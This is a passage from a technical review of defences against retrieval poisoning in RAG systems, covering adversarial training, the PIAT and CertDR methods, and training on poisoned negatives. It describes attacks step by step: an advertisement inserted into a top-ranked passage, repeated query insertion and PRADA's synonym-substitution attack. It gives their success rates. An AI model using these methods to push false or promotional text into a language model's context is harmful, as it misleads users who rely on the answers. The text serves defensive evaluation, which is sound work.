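In sentence injection, the attacker adds unwanted content to a passage that already ranks well, which reverses the usual order of a poisoning attack. For example, Tamber and colleagues appended an advertisement for an unrelated health product to a passage about a medicine containing caffeine. The passage was relevant to a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic, and it scored higher with the advertisement than without it.

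In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) measured how well such passages rank. They took the top-scoring passage for each query, inserted a random sentence at the beginning and ranked the result against the whole MS MARCO corpus. Across five dense retrievers, the altered passage came first in 2.5% to 9.9% of trials and reached the top five in 33.2% to 66.4%. Moving the sentence to the end raised the top-five rate from 34.2% to 59.6% for the retriever BGE-base.

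Tamber and Lin found that classifiers built to detect inserted text often missed it, especially in subjects and writing styles unlike those they were trained on, so filtering out such passages is not an easy alternative to training.

For adversarial training, Tamber and colleagues took sentences from MS MARCO and a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. They kept those with 30 to 300 characters, at least five words, a noun and a verb. They split the sentences into separate training and test sets so that a model could not pass the test by memorising sentences.

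The penalty does not fully prevent this attack because it is zero whenever the altered passage scores the same as its original or just below. If the original ranks first, a copy with an inserted advertisement can rank second without adding to the loss. That would be enough for a system that shows one result, but a RAG system usually passes several passages to its language model, so the advertisement can still reach it. The difference between the first-place and top-five rates in *Illusions of Relevance* suggests that many altered passages already rank just below first place.

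A developer could require the altered passage to score lower than the original by some margin, as Kumar and colleagues do for falsified passages, which give wrong answers. The case for a margin is weaker when the alteration is an inserted advertisement, because the passage still contains the right answer and it isn't obvious how far down the ranking it belongs.

### Inserted queries

For inserted queries, the loss compares the altered passage with the relevant passage instead of its own original:

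$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(q,p^-_q) - s(q,p^+)\big)^2$$

Here $p^-_q$ is a non-relevant passage with the query inserted, and $p^+$ is the relevant passage. Suppose the relevant passage scores 0.80 and inserting the query raises a non-relevant passage's score from 0.55 to 0.75. The penalty is zero despite the large gain. If the insertion raises that score to 0.82, the excess is 0.02, and at a weight of 1,024 the penalty is 0.41.

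This looser rule makes sense because words shared with the query often signal relevance. An FAQ page, for example, may repeat the user's question just before answering it. If the loss penalised every gain from an inserted query, the model might learn to ignore such overlap. Tamber and colleagues also leave out relevant passages, because adding the query to them would not promote anything irrelevant.

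The rule only keeps the relevant passage ranked above non-relevant ones. A non-relevant passage containing the query can still outrank everything except the relevant passage, which would count as a successful attack under the top-20 criterion that Zhong and colleagues used. The rule also depends on correct labels. If a passage labelled non-relevant answers the query better than the one labelled relevant, the penalty pushes the two into the wrong order.

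Attackers can also repeat the query. Tamber and Lin inserted it at the start of random passages and recorded how often the passages reached the top five. Across five retrievers, the rate ranged from 0.0% to 18.4% with one copy of the query and from 34.0% to 46.8% with three. Tamber and colleagues tested their trained models only with single insertions, so a model could do well in their tests and still rank a passage highly when it contains three copies.

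### Paraphrases

Paraphrase training uses a two-sided loss:

$$w \cdot \big(s(q,d') - s(q,d)\big)^2$$

A rewording that keeps the meaning should neither raise nor lower the score. At the retriever's weight of 2,048, the penalty is therefore 0.20 for either a rise or a fall of 0.01. The hinge penalty would be zero for the fall.

Tamber and colleagues had Gemma-3-12b-it, an open language model from Google, paraphrase every passage in the retriever's and reranker's training batches. They told it not to add, remove or change information, and to preserve any errors. These instructions matter because a paraphrase that corrected a mistake or made the answer clearer might deserve a higher score than the original.

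Paraphrases don't depend on the retriever's weights, so a developer can have a language model generate them once before training. For the same reason, they are ordinary rewordings rather than the ones that would raise a passage's score most. Tamber and colleagues found that training on paraphrases gave little protection and left them out of their combined method.

### The combined method

The combined method trains one model on character and word edits, HotFlip replacements, content injection and PGD. To save computation, Tamber and colleagues do not apply every text alteration to every passage. For each passage in the batch, they draw one of the three at random. PGD still applies to the whole batch. For a passage that receives alteration $k$, the combined loss is

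$$L_{\text{comb}} = L(\theta; E) + L(\theta; E + \delta_1) + 2\, w_k P_k$$

The first two terms are the contrastive losses without and with the PGD shift. $P_k$ is the penalty for the chosen alteration before weighting, and $w_k$ is the weight from that alteration's own training method. PGD adds a second contrastive loss, so without the factor of 2, each penalty would count for about half as much relative to the rest of the loss. For the retriever, the doubled weights are 131,072 for character and word edits, 1,024 for HotFlip and 2,048 for content injection.

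Doubling does not make up for the random draw. If the three alterations are equally likely, each applies to only a third of the passages, so each penalty has, on average, about a third of the influence it has when the developer trains on that alteration alone. This may partly explain why a model trained on one kind of alteration sometimes resists it better than the combined model does.

### When an edit improves the passage

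The hinge penalty rests on the assumption that an edit should never make a passage more relevant. This is reasonable for most character edits, which rarely change a text's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort news articles by topic, and the workers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% when the articles contained adversarial character changes. But some edits could make a passage more relevant, since swapping two letters can correct a misspelling and deleting a word can remove a mistake.

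Word replacements are more likely to break the assumption that an edit leaves relevance unchanged. Suppose a user asks about the effects of caffeine, and a passage describes the effects of an unnamed stimulant. Replacing "stimulant" with "caffeine" makes the passage more relevant, so its score should rise. HotFlip is quite likely to find such a replacement, since it searches for tokens that bring the passage closer to the query. Penalizing the change in score would then train the model to ignore a word that affects relevance.

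Tamber and colleagues concede a version of this problem. In one test, they made a single change to each passage and counted any rise in its score as a failure. Some changes were contextual replacements, which a second language model proposed to fit the surrounding words. The failure rate for these remained high even after combined training. They suggest that many of the replacements may have been valid in context, and that small rises in the score may not matter. They did not train on contextual replacements, so the concession directly concerns only the test, but the same objection applies to the HotFlip replacements they did train on.

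Tamber and colleagues made contextual replacements in a passage about trees until it ranked first for the query about caffeine and narcotics. After 113 replacements, the passage described rats that craved coffee and lost muscle strength. It is nonsense and doesn't answer the question, so it clearly should not rank first. But it is closer to the query's subject than the original passage, and a model would not be wrong to score it somewhat higher.

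The harm from the assumption depends on both the number of wrongly penalised edits and the weight of the penalty. A deserved gain of 0.01 brings a penalty of 0.05 at the HotFlip weight but 6.6 at the weight for character and word edits. The larger weight applies mainly to edits that seldom improve a passage, which limits the harm.

A developer could restrict which words the training attack may replace. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a model that classified film reviews, they allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and left common function words unchanged. Under these rules, they found successful attacks of one or two words for only 41 reviews, 2% of those the model had classified correctly. Similar rules in retrieval training would exclude most edits that genuinely improve a passage. But they would also exclude most replacements a poisoner would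 choose, because someone promoting an irrelevant passage does not need to preserve its meaning.

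## Perturbation-invariant training of neural rankers

*Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces perturbation-invariant adversarial training (PIAT), a defence for rerankers that restricts the training attack to synonym replacements. PIAT trains the model to keep the ranking of a whole list similar before and after an attack, whereas one-sided penalties compare two scores.

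### Word-substitution ranking attacks

PIAT defends against an attack introduced in *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The attacker controls a passage that is already among the candidates for a query and tries to raise its rank by replacing words with synonyms. The attacker can see only the order of the results, not the ranker's weights or scores. The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker submits many queries, records the rankings, and trains a substitute model to imitate them. The top result for each query serves as the relevant passage and the others as irrelevant ones.
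2. The substitute model's gradient shows which words in the passage affect its rank most. For MS MARCO passages, which average 58 words, the attacker works on the top 20.
3. Three gradient steps shift the embeddings of these words in the direction that should raise the passage.
4. For each word, the attacker picks the synonym whose embedding is most similar to the shifted one. They check the new rank with the real ranker and keep the change only if the passage has moved up.

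The attack moved up 91.4% of the attacked MS MARCO passages against an undefended BERT reranker, changing only 7.8% of their words on average. That figure counts any rise, even from 95th place to 94th, so it doesn't show how many passages reached the top of the list. In a separate trial on longer documents, human judges thought 85% of the attacked texts were unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals.

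Liu and colleagues describe the attacker's options as a neighbourhood around the original passage $d$:

$$\mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon) = \big\{\, d' : \lVert d'-d\rVert_0 \,/\, \lVert d\rVert \le \epsilon \,\big\}$$

Here $\lVert d'-d\rVert_0$ is the number of word positions at which the two texts differ, and $\lVert d\rVert$ is the number of words in the passage. Each new word must be a synonym of the word it replaces. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the attacker may change up to five words of a 58-word passage. If every word has four synonyms, this neighbourhood contains about 4.8 billion texts. All of them have the same number of words because the attacker can't insert or delete any.

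### Natural, boundary and robust ranking error

Let $\pi_f(q,d)$ be the rank that the model $f$ gives passage $d$ for query $q$, and let $\pi_y(q,d)$ be its true rank, with 1 at the top. The natural ranking error is the share of passages that the model puts at the wrong rank:

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{d}\; \mathbb{I}\{\pi_f(q,d) \ne \pi_y(q,d)\}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

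The boundary ranking error is the share of passages that the model ranks correctly but that some permitted substitution would lift by at least one place. The formal definition uses the rank just above the true one, $\pi_n = \pi_y - 1$. A passage lies near the decision boundary if its neighbourhood contains a $d'$ for which

$$[\pi_f(q,d) - \pi_n]\cdot[\pi_f(q,d') - \pi_n] \le 0$$

For a correctly ranked passage, the first bracket equals 1, so the product can be zero or negative only if the altered passage rises at least one place.

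The robust ranking error is the sum of the two:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

No passage counts twice, because the natural error covers only misranked passages and the boundary error only correctly ranked ones.

Suppose a model gives three passages the scores 5, 2.1 and 2.0, and synonyms can move any one score up or down by at most 0.2. The passages are in the right order, so the natural error is zero. An attacker can raise the third passage to 2.2, above the second, but can't raise the second above the first. The boundary error and the robust error are therefore both one third.

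The sum counts a misranked passage as one error however far an attacker can move it, which is odd for a measure of security. If the model ranks an irrelevant passage 40th when it belongs 60th, an attack that lifts it to first place adds nothing to the robust error.

### Theorem 1

A developer can't compute the boundary error directly because datasets rarely contain true ranks. MS MARCO marks one passage as relevant for most queries and gives no order for the rest. Theorem 1 offers an upper bound that doesn't need the true ranks:

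$$R_{\text{bdy}}(f) \le \mathbb{E}_{d} \max_{d' \in \mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon)} \mathbb{I}\{\pi_f(q,d) \ne \pi_f(q,d')\}$$

The right-hand side is the share of passages that some permitted substitution can move up or down in the ranking. If this share is zero, the model is perturbation-invariant.

Every passage that counts towards the boundary error sits at its true rank, and some permitted substitution lifts it at least one place. That substitution changes its rank, so the passage also counts towards the right-hand side. The right-hand side therefore can't be smaller than the boundary error.

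Liu and colleagues give a longer proof of the theorem, but one step is false. They equate the passages near the decision boundary with the passages whose rank can change. But a passage that the model already places at $\pi_n$ meets the boundary condition even if no substitution can move it. Conversely, a passage that the model ranks far too low can rise by one place without crossing the boundary. The theorem still holds because the direct argument doesn't need this step.

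The same step does affect their claim that the bound is tight. They argue that the bound exceeds the boundary error by no more than the natural error. In the example above, an attacker can lower the second passage from 2.1 to 1.9, which drops it below the third. The bound counts both passages and equals two thirds, whereas the boundary error is one third and the natural error is zero. So even for a model that ranks every passage correctly, the bound can be well above the boundary error. The excess comes from passages that substitutions can only push down, which doesn't help an attacker trying to promote them.

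The bound is also better than the robust error because it counts every passage an attacker can move, including those the model has already misranked. The misranked passages are often the ones an attacker wants to promote.

A ranker can be invariant to perturbations and still rank passages badly. For example, a model that sorted passages by word count would be perfectly invariant, since replacing a word with a one-word synonym doesn't change the count, but its results would be useless. The training loss therefore has to reduce the natural error as well.

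### The training loss

PIAT combines two losses:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{nat}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary contrastive loss on unaltered passages, with some negatives taken from the retrieval stage and others chosen at random. $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how much the model's ranking of a candidate list changes when attacked versions replace some of the passages. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two losses, and Liu and colleagues used 0.5 in their main experiments.

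The second loss takes the model's own ranking of the unaltered list as its target, so it needs no relevance labels and can use the many candidate passages that nobody has judged. However, the loss also preserves the model's mistakes. If the model ranks an irrelevant passage fifth, $L_{\text{adv}}$ trains it to keep that passage fifth under attack, and only $L_{\text{nat}}$ can correct the error.

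To make the altered passages, Liu and colleagues ran the word-substitution attack on 100,000 training queries, a tenth of the total, to save time. For each query, they attacked ten candidates other than the labelled relevant one and allowed up to 20 replacements, more than a third of the words in an average passage. This is a much more thorough training attack than a single HotFlip replacement. In the formula, the altered passage is the text in the neighbourhood with the largest gain in score:

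$$d_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{d' \in \mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon)} \big(f(q,d') - f(q,d)\big)$$

In practice, the attack replaces one word at a time and keeps the replacements that help, so it may miss the worst text in a neighbourhood. A model could therefore have a low training loss even if an attacker could still promote some passages in these neighbourhoods.

### Three ways to compare two rankings

Ranks change in jumps, so gradient descent can't directly reduce the number of changed ranks. Liu and colleagues instead tried three smooth measures of the difference between two rankings.

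**KL divergence.** The first measure turns the scores in each list into shares that add up to 1, using the same softmax as the contrastive loss. If $P_j$ is the share of passage $j$ before the attack and $P'_j$ its share afterwards, the loss for one query is

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{P'_j}$$

Suppose three passages score 2, 1 and 0, and an attack raises the third to 1.5.

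| Passage | Score before | Share before | Score after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.506 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.186 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 1.5 | 0.307 |

The three terms are about 0.181, 0.067 and −0.110, so the loss is about 0.14. Passage C has moved from third place to second.

The loss depends on the scores, so it doesn't track changes in rank exactly. If the attack raised C only to 0.5, the order would stay the same, but the loss would still be 0.012. If B and C had started at 1 and 0.99, raising C by 0.02 would swap them, but the loss would be close to zero. Theorem 1 concerns changes in rank, and Liu and colleagues prove no similar bound for any of the three losses. The theorem motivates the training but doesn't guarantee that a model with a low loss has a low boundary error.

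They also worried that KL divergence gives too small a penalty when an attack lifts the bottom passage to first place. Every other passage drops by only one place, so most of the order survives, but the damage to a search engine could be serious. Their other two measures use the probability of a complete order. This is the probability of drawing the passages in that order, one at a time, when each remaining passage's chance of being drawn next is proportional to the exponential of its score. The order A, B, C has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486 before the attack and 0.506 × 0.378 = 0.191 after it.

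The **ListMLE** loss is the negative logarithm of the original order's probability under the attacked scores. In the example, it is 1.65 with the attack and would be 0.72 without it. Because the loss isn't zero even when nothing changes, the model can also reduce it by spreading its scores further apart. This may reinforce the ordinary ranking as well as its resistance to attack.

**ListNet.** This loss uses KL divergence to compare the probabilities of all possible passage orders, with the attacked list's distribution as the first argument. The three passages in the example have six possible orders, and the loss is 0.37. A list of 100 passages has about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, too many to compute, and Liu and colleagues do not state how they approximated the sum. A common shortcut considers only the probability that each passage comes first. That would turn ListNet into the KL loss with $P$ and $P'$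 exchanged, which gives 0.19 in the example instead of 0.14. The exchange weights each term by the passage's probability after the attack, so a passage that jumps from the bottom to the top raises the loss more.

All three losses penalise falls as well as rises, as paraphrase training does and for the same reason.

### Results on MS MARCO

Liu and colleagues trained three rerankers: BERT, PROP (a version of BERT with additional pre-training for search) and ConvKNRM (an older network that matches short word sequences). BM25 supplied the top 100 MS MARCO passages for each query. They tested the rerankers on 1,000 queries with nine target passages each, one from every block of ten ranks between 11 and 100. An attack succeeded if the altered passage ranked higher than its original.

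They compared PIAT with three other defences.

- Data augmentation adds two copies of each passage with randomly chosen synonyms. It replaces as many words as the attack does, but without searching for harmful ones.
- Ordinary adversarial training adds attacked passages directly to the training data.
- Certified smoothing (CertDR) averages the scores of many randomly altered copies and tries to prove that no permitted attack can bring a passage into the top results.

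The table gives the results for BERT. MRR@10 is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten, so higher is better.

| Training | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, attacked | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1 |
| Data augmentation | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2 |
| CertDR | 0.320 | 0.303 | 56.9 (certified queries only) |
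| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1 |
| PIAT, KL divergence | 0.386 | 0.369 | 41.2 |
| PIAT, ListNet | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1 |
| PIAT, ListMLE | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38.3 |

PIAT with ListNet lowered the attack's success rate by 56 percentage points, although more than a third of attempts still succeeded. Random synonyms alone lowered it by 29 points, so about half the benefit doesn't require an attack during training. Ordinary adversarial training lowered it by another 8 points. PIAT's additional 19 points probably come mainly from its loss function, since both methods train on attacked passages.

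The other rerankers followed the same pattern. For PROP, the attack success rate fell from 90.3% to 51.2% with ordinary adversarial training and to 35.0% with PIAT and ListNet. For ConvKNRM, it fell from 95.1% to 61.3% and 48.3%, respectively. The success rate against BM25 was 56.4%, but those passages were altered to fool BERT, so an attack designed for BM25 might do better.

More surprisingly, PIAT slightly improved ranking on clean passages for all three rerankers, while the other defences made it worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the additional training signal from unlabelled passages. That is plausible, but they did not apply the invariance loss to passages with words replaced by random synonyms. Such a test would show whether the improvement depends on attacked passages or only on training the model to rank two versions of a list alike. If random synonyms were enough, a developer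 could skip the attack and avoid most of the work of preparing the data.

They also varied $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.8. High values made the model considerably easier to attack and barely improved clean ranking. Low values noticeably worsened clean ranking and added little protection. A middle value therefore seems sensible for this dataset and attack. The method improves on standard training, but there is still a trade-off between clean ranking and robustness to attack.

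### Why the figure for certified smoothing is not comparable

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2022) introduces CertDR. The method makes many copies of a passage by replacing its words with random synonyms, then averages the copies' scores into a smoothed score, $\bar f(q,d)$. An attacked passage and its original produce overlapping sets of random copies, so their smoothed scores can't differ by more than $o_d$, which depends on how much the synonym sets overlap.

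This allows a proof for some queries. Let $d_K$ be the last passage in the top $K$ and $d_{K+1}$ the next one down. If

$$\bar f(q,d_K) - \bar f(q,d_{K+1}) - \max_{d} o_d > 0$$

where the maximum covers all passages below the top $K$, no synonym attack on one of them can bring it into the top $K$. For example, if the two scores are 0.8 and 0.3 and the largest $o_d$ is 0.4, the margin is 0.1 and the query passes. The check relies on sampled copies, so Wu and colleagues accept a query only with statistical confidence of at least 95%.

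With BERT on MS MARCO passages, Wu and colleagues certified only 15.0% of 200 queries for the top five and 9.5% for the top ten. The 56.9% success rate in the table covers only certified queries, whereas the other rates cover all 1,000. That rate therefore doesn't show that CertDR protects an average query better than data augmentation, or almost as well as ordinary adversarial training.

An attack can succeed more than half the time on certified queries because the certificate guarantees only that no outside passage will enter the top $K$, while the success rate counts any rise in rank. A passage that climbs from 80th place to 70th counts as a success for the attacker but doesn't violate the guarantee. For an operator who passes five results to a language model, the guarantee may be more useful than a low attack success rate, but only for the minority of queries it covers.

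CertDR also reduces ordinary ranking quality. In the table, BERT's MRR@10 is about 16% lower than with standard training. In Wu and colleagues' own test on longer documents, it fell by about 18%, from 0.443 to 0.364.

### Later tests of related defences

No independent group seems to have published a replication of PIAT. The results above date from 2023, and several of the same researchers worked on PIAT, CertDR and the attack used to test them, which makes a test by another group more valuable.

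*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest later comparison. It tested adversarially trained BERT rerankers on TREC DL 2019, although PIAT was not among them. It also tested its own certified defence, which hides random words in many copies of a passage and combines the results. The table gives top-10 attack success rates for word substitution and for keyword stuffing with words from the query, with each attack allowed to alter up to 5% of a passage.

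| BERT reranker | Word substitution (%) | Keyword stuffing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.6 | 92.9 |
| Training on shifted embeddings | 38.1 | 73.8 |
| Training on text from another attack | 31.0 | 57.1 |
| RobustMask, 60% of words hidden | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| RobustMask, 90% of words hidden | 23.8 | 11.9 |

The published table labels these figures as defence success rates, but the discussion treats them as attack success rates, which is the only reading that fits the results. TREC DL 2019 has 43 queries with detailed relevance labels, so a gap of two or three points may reflect a single query. At that precision, adversarial training did about as well against synonyms as hiding 60% of the words, but RobustMask was clearly better against keyword stuffing.

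*RobustMask* also criticises CertDR for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms. A similar objection applies to PIAT's results, because Liu and colleagues used the same kind of synonym attack in training and testing. An attacker who used a different thesaurus, or a language model, to find replacements could choose words that the reranker was not trained on.

### What the theory leaves out

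The definitions behind PIAT apply to an honest passage $d$ that already has a true rank and then has a few words changed. Corpus poisoning often begins with a passage written from scratch, which has no original for comparison. Even if an operator called such a passage irrelevant and assigned it a low true rank, the attacker could choose any text, and knowing that synonyms can't improve the passage would help little if it already ranked first.

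The theory also excludes unrestricted token replacement, such as HotFlip's, and some simpler edits, such as overwriting part of a passage with query terms. When Wu and colleagues tried overwriting, 99.5% of the passages moved up in the ranking, more than with synonyms. Spam filters and human readers catch it more easily than synonym substitution, which is one reason to study synonyms separately.

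Lowering $\epsilon$ doesn't address this problem, because an attacker may need very few changes. *One Word is Enough* (2026) reports success rates of around 50% from a single word related to the query. One word in a 58-word passage is less than 2% of the text, but if it isn't a synonym of the word it replaces, the attack lies outside the neighbourhood even when $\epsilon$ is large. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024) combines changes of different sizes within one passage.

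PIAT faces a different problem in first-stage retrieval. It compares rankings of about 100 candidates, where a small change in score may leave the order intact. When a dense retriever ranks a whole corpus, many passages have nearly identical scores, so almost any substitution would move a passage by at least one place. The right-hand side of Theorem 1 would then be close to 1, making the bound nearly useless, since a bound of 1 holds for every model. A developer also couldn't compute the loss over the full list at each training step.

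Defining robustness by the top results alone avoids part of this difficulty. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey by several of the researchers behind PIAT, calls a model robust if an attack changes a top-$K$ quality measure by no more than a tolerance $\delta$. Moving a passage from the four-millionth place to the three-millionth doesn't make a model less robust by this definition. For the BERT rerankers above, MRR@10 fell by 0.061 under attack with standard training and by 0.016 with PIAT and ListNet. The same measure works for a retriever, but Theorem 1 doesn't bound it, and Liu and colleagues tested PIAT only on rerankers. Those tests don't show whether similar training would keep a poisoned passage off the short list, because BM25 had already put every target passage on it.

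## Training on synthetic poisoned passages as negatives

Developers can also prepare complete poisoned passages in advance and use them as negatives. The poisoned passage replaces $p^-$ in the loss, while the query and the genuine passage stay the same. PIAT and the one-sided penalties compare a passage with its own altered copy, but this method trains the model to rank the poisoned passage below the genuine one, however the attacker produced it. It needs no new loss function, so developers can add it to an existing retriever fairly easily. It is harder to choose poisoned passages that teach the model to recognize features that an attacker can't avoid.

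### How poisoned negatives differ from hard negatives

Hard-negative mining searches an existing corpus for irrelevant passages that the model ranks highly. For the question "When did the Suez Canal open?", it might find a passage about the opening of the Panama Canal. That passage should rank low because it is about the wrong canal. A poisoned negative might describe the Suez Canal accurately but give the wrong year for its opening, so the only reason to rank it low is that its answer is false.

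Hard negatives and poisoned passages are not always clearly distinct. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* defines hard negatives as misleading but plausible passages, which would cover many poisoned ones. It lists training on typos and misspellings separately, since that training prepares a model for noise rather than deception.

The word "adversarial" also has an older meaning in search research. It describes training in which two networks compete, one picking difficult passages from the corpus and the other learning to reject them. *Adversarial Sampling and Training for Semi-Supervised Information Retrieval*, a 2018 paper on document search, uses the word partly in this sense. Such methods aim to improve ranking. They take their negatives from the ordinary collection, so the model never trains on passages written to deceive it.

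### The retriever layer of RAGuard

Kumar and colleagues used poisoned negatives for the first of RAGuard's two defences. (*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a different system with the same name, which retrieves more documents than usual and filters them.) To make the negatives, Kumar and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct passages in three ways. The examples in the table are invented and start from the sentence "The Suez Canal opened in November 1869 after ten years of construction."

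| Type of poison | What the language model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Appends false statements | "... It closed a year later and reopened in 1875." |
| Contradiction | Reverses or replaces key facts | "The Suez Canal opened in November 1896 ..." |
| False reasoning | Adds misleading steps or corrupts intermediate claims | "Work began in 1859 and took fifteen years, so the canal opened in 1874." |

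A fabricated passage can still contain the correct answer, as this one does. It should rank below the clean passage, but it is more useful than a passage on another subject.

Kumar and colleagues' Natural Questions set had 1,000 samples, 300 of them poisoned, with equal numbers of each poison type. The negative for each poisoned sample was a false version of its correct passage, and the negative for each of the other 700 was a random clean passage from the corpus. They wrote new poisons instead of using existing collections of false passages because they wanted to control the types and proportion of poison in each test.

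They fine-tuned all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder, with a triplet loss:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; s(q,d^-) - s(q,d^+) + 0.2\big)$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, $d^+$ is the correct passage and $d^-$ is the negative. The loss is zero when the correct passage scores higher than the negative by at least the margin, 0.2.

Suppose the correct passage about the Suez Canal scores 0.74 and the version with the wrong year scores 0.73. The loss is 0.73 − 0.74 + 0.2 = 0.19, even though the passages are already in the right order. If training moves the scores to 0.76 and 0.60, the loss falls to 0.04, and at 0.76 and 0.56 it reaches zero. A random passage about coral reefs might score 0.08, which gives 0.08 − 0.74 + 0.2 = −0.46. Because this is negative, the loss is zero from the start, and the model learns nothing from that example.

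A margin of 0.2 is large for passages that differ by one year. With the contrastive loss and a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.05 reduces the loss from such a pair to about 0.007, whereas the triplet loss stays above zero until the lead reaches 0.2. For vectors of length one, a lead of 0.2 is possible only if the cosine similarity between the two passages is 0.98 or less. The encoder therefore has to turn a small change in wording into a noticeable change in the vector, directed away from the query.

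Kumar and colleagues chose this loss over a contrastive loss with in-batch negatives because they wanted to compare each correct passage directly with its false version. They trained for three epochs in batches of 16, which is fewer than 200 weight updates if they used all 1,000 samples for training.

### Results without the answer-stage filter

RAGuard's second defence filters passages after retrieval, so the effect of training can be measured only in runs without that filter. Kumar and colleagues compared the trained retriever with one fine-tuned only on clean examples. They counted an attack as successful if a poisoned passage outranked the correct one and misled GPT-4o-mini, the language model that wrote the answers. They included only queries with a poisoned passage among the retrieved candidates. The success counts below are calculated from the published rates.

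| Poisoned share of the data | Attackable queries | Successes, clean training | Successes, poisoned negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 (6.1%) | 3 (9.1%) |
| 10% | 69 | 7 (10.1%) | 5 (7.2%) |
| 20% | 139 | 4 (2.9%) | 9 (6.5%) |
| 30% | 190 | 10 (5.3%) | 13 (6.8%) |

Training on poisoned passages lowered the attack success rate only at the 10% ratio, where it prevented two attacks. At the other three ratios, the retriever trained this way did worse. Across all four, attacks succeeded 23 times against the retriever with clean training and 30 times against the one trained on poison. The same queries may appear at several ratios, so these totals are only a rough guide, but they are not evidence of a benefit.

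They don't show that the training does harm either, because the samples are too small. An approximate 95% interval for a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ queries is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Even with 190 queries, a rate of 0.101 would have an interval of ±0.04, or roughly 0.06 to 0.14, which includes the trained retriever's rate of 0.072. Only 69 queries were available at 10% poisoning, which widens the interval to ±0.07. A study that tested the retrievers on separate queries would need about 1,500 attackable queries for each retriever to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 0.101 to 0.072.

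The interval accounts only for variation in the choice of queries, not for differences between training runs, and each condition had one run. GPT-4o-mini's output was also somewhat random, which can change whether a particular attack succeeds. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and plan runs with more seeds.

A larger test used NFCorpus, a collection of medical and scientific texts, with 30% of the corpus poisoned and 2,481 attackable queries. The attack succeeded on 0.8% of queries with clean training and 0.7% with poisoned negatives, a difference of at most four queries. Even without an attack, both retrievers placed the correct document in the top five for only about 2% of queries, so the low attack success rates are weak evidence of resistance to poison.

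Attacks on undefended BM25 never succeeded at the three lower ratios and succeeded 1.1% of the time at 30%. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a limit of their attack, because the rewrites kept most of the original keywords and were not designed to fool keyword search. BM25 was not a practical alternative here, because it placed the correct passage in the top five for only about 7% of queries.

### Why recall rose

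The training most clearly improved ordinary retrieval. At 10% poisoning, Recall@5, the share of queries with the correct passage in the top five, was 0.319 for the retriever trained on poisoned negatives and 0.259 for the clean-trained one. The 0.319 is also higher than the 0.282 the clean-trained retriever achieved on an unpoisoned corpus. These figures cover 1,000 queries, so the gap at 10% poisoning is probably not due to chance.

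Kumar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the rewrites, which resemble passages that answer the question. The triplet loss can fall because the false passage's score goes down or because the correct passage's score goes up. A higher score for the correct passage helps it outrank every other passage, including unpoisoned ones.

The choice of comparison probably widened the gap. The clean-trained retriever learned from random negatives, most of which would produce no loss, while the other retriever had difficult negatives in 30% of its examples. Ordinary hard negatives might have improved recall just as much, so a retriever trained on negatives selected by BM25 would have been a useful control.

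Training and test queries may also overlap, since the Natural Questions set has 1,000 samples in total and the recall figures come from 1,000 queries. Kumar and colleagues warn that the retriever may have partly memorised which passages are correct for the training queries.

The trained retriever's recall was higher on the poisoned corpora (0.318 to 0.327) than on the clean one (0.301). Adding passages to a corpus can't improve the rank of the correct passage, because it only adds competitors, so something else must have differed between the runs. One possibility is that the poisoned samples replaced some clean passages that had competed with the correct one.

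Recall does not measure resistance to poison. If a false passage ranks first and the correct one second, Recall@5 counts the query as a success, although the language model may repeat the false answer. At 5%, 20% and 30% poisoning, the retriever trained with poisoned negatives had both higher recall and a higher attack success rate than the clean-trained one.

### Relevance and truth

Training on poisoned negatives requires a retriever to distinguish true passages from false ones, which it was not built to do. A passage with the wrong year is as relevant to a question about the Suez Canal as one with the right year, and a reader who didn't know the date couldn't choose between them. The model can rank them correctly only if it has learned the date or can detect some other sign that one passage is false.

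Existing retrievers seem to encode few such facts, or at least not to use them. Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile*, tested 12 retrievers and rerankers built on large language models. Each question gave the start of a text and four possible continuations, one true and three with a small factual error. In one example, the true continuation mentioned a "Telegraph Bill" and a false one a "Wireless Bill". The retrievers typically chose the true continuation 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The language models they were built from scored 60% to 70%.

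The comparison is not exact, because the language models chose the most probable continuation, while the retrievers chose the one with the most similar vector. A fact that a language model gets right might still be stored in its retriever version without affecting the similarity scores, but only those scores matter for poisoning.

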